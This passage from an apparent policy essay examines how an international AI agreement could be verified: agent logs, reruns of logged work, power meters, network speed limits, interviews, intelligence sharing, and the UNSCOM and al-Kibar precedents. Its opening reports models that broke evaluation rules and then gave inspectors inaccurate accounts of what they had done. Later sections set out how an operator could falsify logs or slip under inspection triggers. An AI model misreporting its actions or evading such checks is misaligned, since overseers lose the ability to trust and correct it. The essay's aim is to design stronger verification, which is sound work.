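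An AI agent might also give inspectors false answers. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes cybersecurity tests in which every model examined sometimes broke the rules. When testers asked about it, the models did not consistently admit what they had done, and called it wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules, since models that did describe the forbidden action often described it as allowed. Nobody had told these models to cheat, but an operator could train a model to lie to inspectors.

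Interviewing people worked at Vector because the technical staff and the directors gave different answers. A single round of training might make every copy of an AI model give the same false answer. Agreement among a thousand copies would therefore prove very little, and comparing their answers would help inspectors only if the operator had been careless.

Scher and Thiergart consider the more ambitious idea of designing AI systems that refuse to violate international agreements. They think a few years of research could probably achieve this for the systems of the time, but that it might be extremely difficult for much more capable ones. Such a model would be most useful at declared sites where only approved models may run, since it could stop employees from breaking the rules without their government's knowledge. A government running its own secret project could choose a model without that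 training.

Inspectors could still use interviews to decide where to look. If an agent reads its transcripts and points to an experiment that doesn't match the declared plan, inspectors can check the code and the chips' activity. UNSCOM had good reason to check Kamal's claims about the weapons too, even though they were largely true.

### Erasing the evidence

Data are much easier to destroy than the uranium particles at al-Kibar, which survived explosives and bulldozers. Many storage drives encrypt everything they hold, so an operator can make the contents unreadable in seconds by erasing the key.

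Shorter notice would therefore do little to protect records. Biopreparat's staff had months to clean up, and the inspectors outside Iraq's irrigation ministry waited 18 hours. Even if an inspection team arrived one hour after announcing its visit, an operator could erase the logs while the team was still at the gate. Short notice would still help inspectors find chips, cables and cooling equipment, which take much longer to move than logs take to erase.

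To protect the data, inspectors have to collect the log's fingerprints continuously, starting before they suspect anything. A log that started after the chips began running would miss their earlier work, just as UNSCOM's cameras at al-Hakam were installed too late to record the plant's weapons work.

An operator can rewrite anything logged since the last fingerprint, so how often inspectors need a new one depends on how much computing the operator could do in between. At the efficiency assumed in the introduction, 10,000 H100s can complete 10^22 FLOP, the lower threshold in MIRI's draft, in about 42 minutes. If inspectors received one fingerprint a day, an operator would have time to complete about 34 runs of that size and replace them in the log with something harmless, compared with about a quarter of a run if they received one every ten minutes. A fingerprint is only a short string, so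 sending one that often takes very little bandwidth.

Inspectors couldn't tell from a gap in the log what the operator had deleted, just as they couldn't tell from the missing growth medium what Iraq had done with its anthrax. The parties should decide beforehand how much missing data counts as a violation in itself, allowing for failed drives. They could also require a second copy of the full log to be kept at the site, in sealed storage that neither side could open alone. Inspectors would then take away only fingerprints, which would partly answer Daley's objection that a rival could keep the records and study them later with better AI. The two sides could destroy the sealed copy together after a few years, but the sooner they did, the less they could recheck if a defector came forward later.

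### Checking work inside a declared data center

Inspectors at a declared data center can check the log by rerunning some of the work it lists. This is the nearest substitute for swabbing, which can't show what a chip computed. The operator hands over the code, the data and the state of the model at the start and end of a chosen segment. A computer that both sides have checked then repeats the segment and compares its result with the end state the operator supplied.

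Suppose an operator with 10,000 H100s reports 1,000 equal segments of work each month, but invents ten of them and uses that time for forbidden work. If inspectors rerun 50 segments at random, they have about a 40% chance of picking at least one invented segment. Ten segments a month come to about 10^23 FLOP, so hiding a run of 10^24 FLOP would take ten months. The operator would have less than a 1% chance of passing all ten monthly checks.

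Small experiments are harder to catch. A single segment is about 10^22 FLOP, so an operator who needed only one run at the lower threshold could invent one segment and face a 5% risk of being caught. To raise that risk to 50%, inspectors would have to rerun half of all segments, on a trusted cluster about half the size of the data center. Rerunning 5% would take only about 500 H100s.

An operator could also run every declared job but overstate how long each took. The reruns would match, and the operator could use the spare time for something else. Inspectors would therefore need a good estimate of how long each job should take. Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved research problem, along with spotting code and data designed to fool a partial rerun.

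Inspectors can use power meters to catch an operator who logs busy chips as idle, but the meters are less useful for working out what busy chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart expect it to be difficult to tell permitted work from forbidden work by power use when a state is trying to make the readings misleading. It might become feasible if inspectors got temporary access to the code, because they could then learn the pattern of power use for each declared kind of work.

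Network traffic is more revealing. Chips that train a large model together exchange huge amounts of data, and Baker and colleagues suggest that devices approved by both sides could intercept this traffic and compare it with the declared work. Scher and Thiergart particularly like the simpler method of limiting connection speeds. For example, chips could have fast links within groups of 128 and very slow links to everything outside. The slow links would be fast enough for answering users' questions but too slow for the groups to train a large model together, and inspectors wouldn't have to see any code.

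By the same arithmetic as before, one group of 128 H100s would need about 226 days to reach 10^24 FLOP and only 54 hours to reach 10^22. So the speed limit makes large training runs impractical, but a research agent could still run small experiments inside a single group.

| Method | What it would show | What it would miss | What the parties would have to agree first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning logged work | Jobs that the operator invented, if inspectors pick one | A single small run; real jobs with exaggerated times | The size of the sample and how closely results must match |
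| Power meters | Busy chips that the log lists as idle | What the chips were computing | Who installs and tests the meters |
| Network taps or speed limits | The heavy traffic of a large training run, which speed limits would prevent | Experiments within one small group of chips | The size of the groups and the speed between them |
| Sampling transcripts | Code, commands and any stated purpose | Unwritten reasoning and disguised commands | Access to raw reasoning, and whose AI reads it |
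| Interviewing staff | Contradictions, and sites missing from the records | Whatever loyal or uninformed staff don't reveal | Which jobs the right to interview covers |

Most of the equipment doesn't exist yet in a form that could withstand a determined state. Scher and Thiergart think that in less than two years engineers could design and test one version of a secure processor that sits beside each AI chip, and then add it to existing chips. It could save snapshots of the chip's memory for comparison with the declared work. Until such devices are ready, Scher and Thiergart would rely more on people going into data centers. The MIRI draft would also start by giving inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips. Baker and colleagues likewise expect that states could get around the technical methods until there is much more research. They think interviews and whistleblower programs need relatively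 little preparation, but those are the methods that research agents weaken.

The technical methods also suit research agents less well than large training runs. Baker and colleagues designed theirs for work that uses thousands of chips for months, but an agent may run many short, varied experiments in a day. Its work may also depend on a web page that has since changed or on a message from another agent, so nobody could repeat it exactly without a saved copy of everything the agent read. The agreed rule on what an agent must log should cover these inputs as well as its actions.

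IFP recommends that government and industry build a fully verifiable data center, which would be a good place to test inspection methods before a treaty depends on them. One team could play the operator and hide a small training experiment among ordinary agent work. Repeated trials would show how often inspectors catch it.

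## Would states share secret evidence and act on it?

Inspectors can't rerun an operator's work or interview its staff until they know which data center to visit. To find an undeclared one, they would often need a tip from an intelligence agency, and in the historical cases governments were slow to share what their agencies knew. Sharing the evidence didn't guarantee an effective response either.

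### What governments did with what they knew

After Vladimir Pasechnik defected in 1989, Britain and the United States raised his evidence privately with the Soviet leadership. A formal complaint to the Security Council would have met a Soviet veto, and a public accusation might have weakened Gorbachev, with whom both governments were negotiating other agreements. Private pressure got their experts into four institutes about 15 months after he defected, but it left most of the convention's other members without the evidence.

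The United States had photographs from inside al-Kibar by the spring of 2007 but did not give its evidence to the IAEA until 24 April 2008, more than seven months after Israel bombed the reactor. The Washington Times (2008) quotes an American intelligence official as saying that if the details had come out sooner, Syria would have felt "great pressure to retaliate". That explains why the United States kept the evidence secret after the strike, but not why it did so before. Israel and the United States presumably feared that questions from inspectors would alert Syria, which could then have stalled until the reactor held fuel and was much more dangerous to bomb.

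The officials also hoped the disclosure would press North Korea to reveal its nuclear dealings abroad, so diplomacy influenced the timing at least as much as inspectors' needs did. In his *Statement by IAEA Director General Mohamed ElBaradei* (2008), ElBaradei deplored the delay. He also objected that Israel's use of force undermined "the due process of verification", according to UN News' *UN nuclear agency to probe claim on Syrian installation bombed by Israel*. The delay mattered in practice because inspectors could have asked to enter an intact reactor in 2007, before the bombing.

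Western governments waited to disclose Fordow partly because they wanted to be sure. According to the American talking points in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Qom Q As*, the United States always meant to disclose the site with the "strongest possible case". It began consulting its partners in the summer of 2009 and wanted a finished briefing by the third week of September. Crail reports that the plan was to reveal the plant early in any talks with Iran.

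American officials briefed IAEA staff in New York two days after Iran's letter of 21 September, and in Vienna the day after that, according to Fox News' *U.S. Officials Found Clues Revealing Iran Nuclear Site*. Global Issues' *U.S. Story on Iran Nuke Facility Doesn't Add Up* (2009) finds it suspicious that officials had prepared a briefing for the agency over the summer but not given it, though the delay is consistent with a plan to save the evidence for the talks due to start on 1 October.

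The delay at Fordow is the easiest to defend. Another false accusation so soon after the invasion of Iraq would have done great damage, and Iran hadn't installed any centrifuges yet. Still, disclosure didn't stop Iran from finishing the plant.

Governments also withhold evidence to protect the people and technology that produced it. Walsh explains in *Intelligence Sharing* that a target who learns how an agency is watching can take countermeasures. If the al-Kibar photographs came from Ibrahim Othman's computer, as seems likely, Syria could have worked out from the published pictures whose files Israel had copied. Walsh adds that whoever receives intelligence usually can't check whether it is accurate or complete, a problem UNSCOM had for most of its existence.

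### How UNSCOM came to depend on intelligence agencies

Rolf Ekeus expected a quick technical job when he became UNSCOM's chairman in 1991. He recalls in *Yale-UN Oral History* (Ekeus 2000) that he assumed Iraq would gladly give up its weapons to regain $15–20 billion a year in oil sales. But when the first chemical weapons team reached Al Muthanna that May, it found the remains of documents that Iraqi staff had just burned. Once it was clear that Iraq was lying, UNSCOM asked foreign intelligence services for help.

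Governments gave UNSCOM a great deal of intelligence support. The United States leased it a U-2 reconnaissance plane, which flew over Iraq once or twice a week with an American pilot who was formally under UNSCOM's command. With Britain, Canada and Australia, the United States also set up an office in Bahrain called Gateway, where inspectors received secret briefings before they went into Iraq. Gateway stayed under American control because the information was sensitive.

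Most of the inspectors came from governments too. In *Yale-UN Oral History Interview* (2001), UNSCOM's spokesman, Ewen Buchanan, says that national governments supplied and paid the professional staff, and that the British Foreign Office paid his own salary. UNSCOM's own funds covered secretaries, accountants and about $100 a day for each inspector's costs in Iraq. An inspector might therefore work for the United Nations for a few months and then return to an army or ministry that wanted to know what he or she had seen.

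Ekeus claims that the arrangement let UNSCOM know more about Iraq's weapons than any single intelligence service, because each service gave it information that the others didn't have. But inspectors needed a constant supply of new leads. As early as June 1992, The Washington Post's *Nuclear Needles in an Iraqi Haystack* (1992) warned that leads were running out.

UNSCOM's inspectors needed intelligence even more after Hussein Kamal's defection, when they began to investigate the organizations behind Iraq's concealment. Scott Ritter claimed in a 1998 talk, summarized by The Washington Institute, that Iraq changed its concealment methods every 30 days, so a lead was useful only if inspectors could act on it quickly.

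Ritter had already looked for a faster source. A January 1999 Washington Post article, reproduced in Klevnas's *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*, describes what Ritter arranged. On a trip to Israel, he asked its intelligence service for commercial radio scanners and recorders that inspectors could carry. Ekeus approved the missions in 1996. Inspectors recorded the coded radio traffic of Iraq's security services, and couriers took the recordings to Israel, Britain and the United States for decoding.

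The recordings included warnings that inspectors were on their way and orders to hide forbidden material. But by the time analysts had decoded them, the inspection was over, so UNSCOM could use them only to learn how the concealment worked.

According to Time, inspectors carried the scanners in backpacks, and by the end of 1997 UNSCOM's new chairman, Richard Butler, worried about what would happen if Iraq searched them. In March 1998 the United States took over the operation and installed automatic equipment that sent the signals by satellite to the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service. Israel had given UNSCOM complete transcripts, but the NSA provided only extracts, which only Butler and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, could see.

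### The espionage charge

Iraq had accused the inspectors of spying since 1991. In January 1999, a few weeks after American and British aircraft bombed Iraq, American newspapers reported that the accusation was partly true. American officials confirmed that the United States had intercepted the Iraqi security services' radio traffic through UNSCOM. They also conceded that Washington had kept some of the material, including information that might help it destabilize Saddam Hussein's government. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, the newspapers reported that such information had helped the United States choose targets for the December bombing.

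A second report, in March, was worse for the United States. UNSCOM had a system that relayed pictures from its cameras at Iraqi factories to its office in Baghdad. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* recounts the Washington Post's claim that the American technicians who installed the system in 1996 hid antennas in it without UNSCOM's knowledge. According to the Post, the antennas picked up messages between Iraqi commanders and their units, and the messages had nothing to do with banned weapons. The Post relied on unnamed officials, and the White House and State Department refused to comment directly.

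According to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, Ritter went further in a book, claiming that nine CIA officials were on an inspection team in Iraq during a coup attempt in June 1996 and might have organized it. He didn't prove all of his claims. A White House spokesman denied that the United States had used any intelligence gathered for UNSCOM to try to change Iraq's government.

Buchanan separates two accusations that people often confuse. One is that UNSCOM knowingly spied for the United States, and the other is that the United States used UNSCOM without its knowledge. The evidence for the second is much stronger.

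### UNSCOM's defense and what the affair cost

UNSCOM had good reason to use the original scanners. The organizations that hid weapons also protected Saddam Hussein and used the same coded radio frequencies for both, so nobody could listen to one activity without hearing the other. Ekeus said he had warned members of the Security Council about this in early 1997. The Council's resolutions let UNSCOM use sensors and asked governments to help it. Ekeus also said that Iraq was listening to the inspectors, that people of several nationalities took part in UNSCOM's listening, and that no American led it.

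He also made inspectors sign contracts to report only to him. When governments asked for inspection reports, he removed sensitive details such as the names of companies that supplied Iraq. Buchanan is less confident that such rules worked, and thinks it was impossible to stop inspectors from telling their own governments what they learned.

This defense doesn't cover the later operations well. Butler denied that UNSCOM had spied for the United States, and he may have believed this. But after March 1998 UNSCOM had no independent way to tell what Washington was collecting or holding back. Its officials became so suspicious that the Americans arranged for them to visit the NSA and see the raw material. Ekeus called the alleged undercover use of UNSCOM "stupid beyond belief", partly because it gave Russia and others a reason to attack the inspectors.

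Arms Control Today thought the reports might have "fatally undermined" UNSCOM's credibility. Iraq had already stopped cooperating and the Council was divided over sanctions, which also contributed to UNSCOM's end. In March 1999 a panel chaired by Brazil's ambassador, Celso Amorim, recommended that the United Nations employ inspectors directly where possible and that the relationship with intelligence agencies be "one-way only" (Amorim 1999, *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*). Governments would give inspectors information and get none in return. The Council replaced UNSCOM that December with a new body that followed these rules.

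The one-way rule has a drawback. The Institute for Science and International Security points out that inspectors who found equipment with both civilian and military uses routinely asked the supplier's government about it, and that governments could use inspectors' findings to prosecute illegal exporters. It distinguishes this from spying, where a state uses inspections for purposes outside their mandate. The distinction is sound, but an inspected state cannot easily check which is happening.

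Buchanan doubts that governments will ever again share secrets with inspectors as freely as they did with UNSCOM. He attributes that openness to the unusual period after the Gulf War and the Cold War, and thinks the spying allegations have made governments more cautious.

### Who inspects and who accuses

The Alva Myrdal Centre's treaty data help explain why states rarely give this work to outsiders. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that parties to bilateral treaties inspect each other 95% of the time and use inspectors from an international organization 4.9% of the time. Multilateral treaties use such inspectors 47.4% of the time.

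In the data, ten clauses forbid interference with national technical means and seven forbid concealment from them, all in bilateral treaties. A similar ban in an AI agreement would need careful wording, because some ordinary data centers have no cooling equipment visible in satellite images. The parties could require the owner of any such building to declare it and explain the design.

*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) uses the same database to score 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on how intensively they provide for verification. START I scored highest, at 58.69, and the Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82. The scores depend on weights the researchers chose, and they measure what a treaty provides for, not how well it worked, but the pattern is plausible. Wan and colleagues attribute the strong American–Soviet treaties to political symmetry, because each side had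 as much reason and ability as the other to demand inspections. They expect AI agreements to start with reporting rules and triggers for inspection, since deep access to AI systems would be much harder to get.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues also claim that states don't invoke challenge inspections against a violator with a powerful patron, and they propose automatic triggers for this reason. They give no figures, and the claim can't be checked against the Chemical Weapons Convention because its members have never used challenge inspections. But it makes sense, since an accuser risks a quarrel with the patron as well as with the accused.

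### Automatic triggers and false alarms

Such a trigger might be a jump in a data center's power use that its log doesn't explain. Andersson Sundén and colleagues don't settle how sensitive the triggers should be, though whether the system would work depends on it.

Suppose inspectors monitor 1,000 declared data centers, and in a given month five of them (0.5%) are breaking the rules. The trigger catches 90% of violators and wrongly flags 2% of innocent sites. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a flagged site is really a violator:

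P(violation given an alarm) = (0.9 × 0.005) ÷ (0.9 × 0.005 + 0.02 × 0.995) ≈ 18%

So a trigger that sounds accurate would produce about four false alarms for every correct one. Innocent sites are so much more common that even a small error rate among them produces more alarms than the real violations do. The table shows how the result changes with other assumptions.

| Violators among 1,000 sites | What triggers an inspection | Real alarms a month | False alarms a month | Chance that an alarm is real |
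|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | One sign, with 2% false alarms | 4.5 | 20 | 18% |
| 1 | One sign, with 2% false alarms | 0.9 | 20 | 4% |
| 5 | One sign, with 0.2% false alarms | 4.5 | 2 | 69% |
| 5 | Two independent signs | 3.6 | 1 | 78% |

The last row adds a second sign, such as unusual network traffic, that appears at 80% of violating sites and 5% of innocent ones. Requiring both signs removes nearly all the false alarms but misses 28% of the violators instead of 10%. The two signs also have to be independent, because the second adds much less if one faulty sensor system can produce both.

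Ekeus estimated that when UNSCOM looked more closely at places that had seemed suspicious from the air, about 90% turned out to be innocent and 10% were serious. Iraq had hidden weapons programs, so the share of serious cases would have been lower in a country that was complying.

UNSCOM could tolerate that error rate because checking a site often took little more than a helicopter flight. An 18% chance of a violation is likewise enough to justify visiting a data center, but not punishing its owner. An agreement should therefore allow visits on weak evidence and require much stronger evidence for penalties. Some governments would still see twenty unnecessary visits a month as spying, especially if most of the alarms came from one country.

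A cheating state would also know the trigger, because it had helped negotiate it, and could keep its activity just below the threshold. Some random visits would make that riskier. But no such trigger would expose an undeclared data center that sends inspectors no data. To find those sites, inspectors would probably still need some government to share what its spies or satellites had found.

### Accusing a rival AI power

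In an agreement between only the United States and China, any accusation of cheating would have to come from one of the two. Both have a veto in the Security Council, so neither could expect the Council to act against the other. Other countries might dismiss the accusation as part of the rivalry. A neutral inspectorate would be a more credible accuser, but many of its tips would come from the governments it was inspecting.

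UNSCOM's experience suggests that the inspectorate should pay its own staff and buy its own satellite pictures. It also suggests that each side should be able to take apart a random sample of the monitoring devices before anyone installs them in its data centers, because a government would fear hidden antennas like these inside a network monitor. A strict one-way rule would be a mistake, though, because inspectors who find an unexplained chip need to ask the maker who bought it. The parties could let them ask about a serial number without revealing where they found the chip.

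Inspectors could protect a source by making the visit that follows a tip look routine. If they already make 50 short-notice visits a year, a 51st to a site that a spy has identified needn't look unusual. Ekeus shared UNSCOM's targets only with the mission planner and the operations officer, and didn't tell the teams until they had reached Iraq. Disguising a visit would work best if inspectors could make routine visits to buildings that aren't declared data centers, which the two governments would have to accept in advance.

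Inspectors should treat detailed tips with as much caution as vague ones. In 1998 Ritter claimed that Iraq was hiding three nuclear weapons that were complete except for their cores. His information included officers' names and the type of truck that moved the parts. Yet Iraq had no militarily significant stocks of banned weapons by April 2003, as Duelfer (2010) acknowledges. Before accusing anyone, inspectors should look for something that both sides can check, such as serial numbers or a power connection.

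A response as slow as those in the nuclear cases would often come too late. Inspectors reached Fordow five weeks after Iran's letter, but 100,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days at the efficiency assumed in the introduction. The evidence on al-Kibar took about a year to reach the IAEA, which is long enough for 10,000 H100s to complete the same run.

At a declared site, the agreement could let inspectors pause the suspicious work while they investigate. If a chip-hour is worth $2, a three-day pause at a site with 10,000 H100s costs about $1.4 million, so 20 such false alarms a month would cost about $29 million a month. Governments could afford to compensate the owners. They would find it harder to accept pauses at sites their armies or hospitals depend on, and might want those sites exempted.

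Inspectors couldn't pause work at an undeclared site they weren't allowed to enter. The other government could stop selling chips, impose sanctions or drop its own limits on AI development. It could also attack the site, as Israel did at al-Kibar, but an attack on a nuclear power could start a far worse conflict. A government that still benefits from the agreement might prefer to complain privately, as Britain and the United States did over Biopreparat, and let the violation continue. To make that less likely, the parties could agree on limited responses, such as temporarily halting chip deliveries after a refused visit. A government could then act on a violation without ending the agreement.
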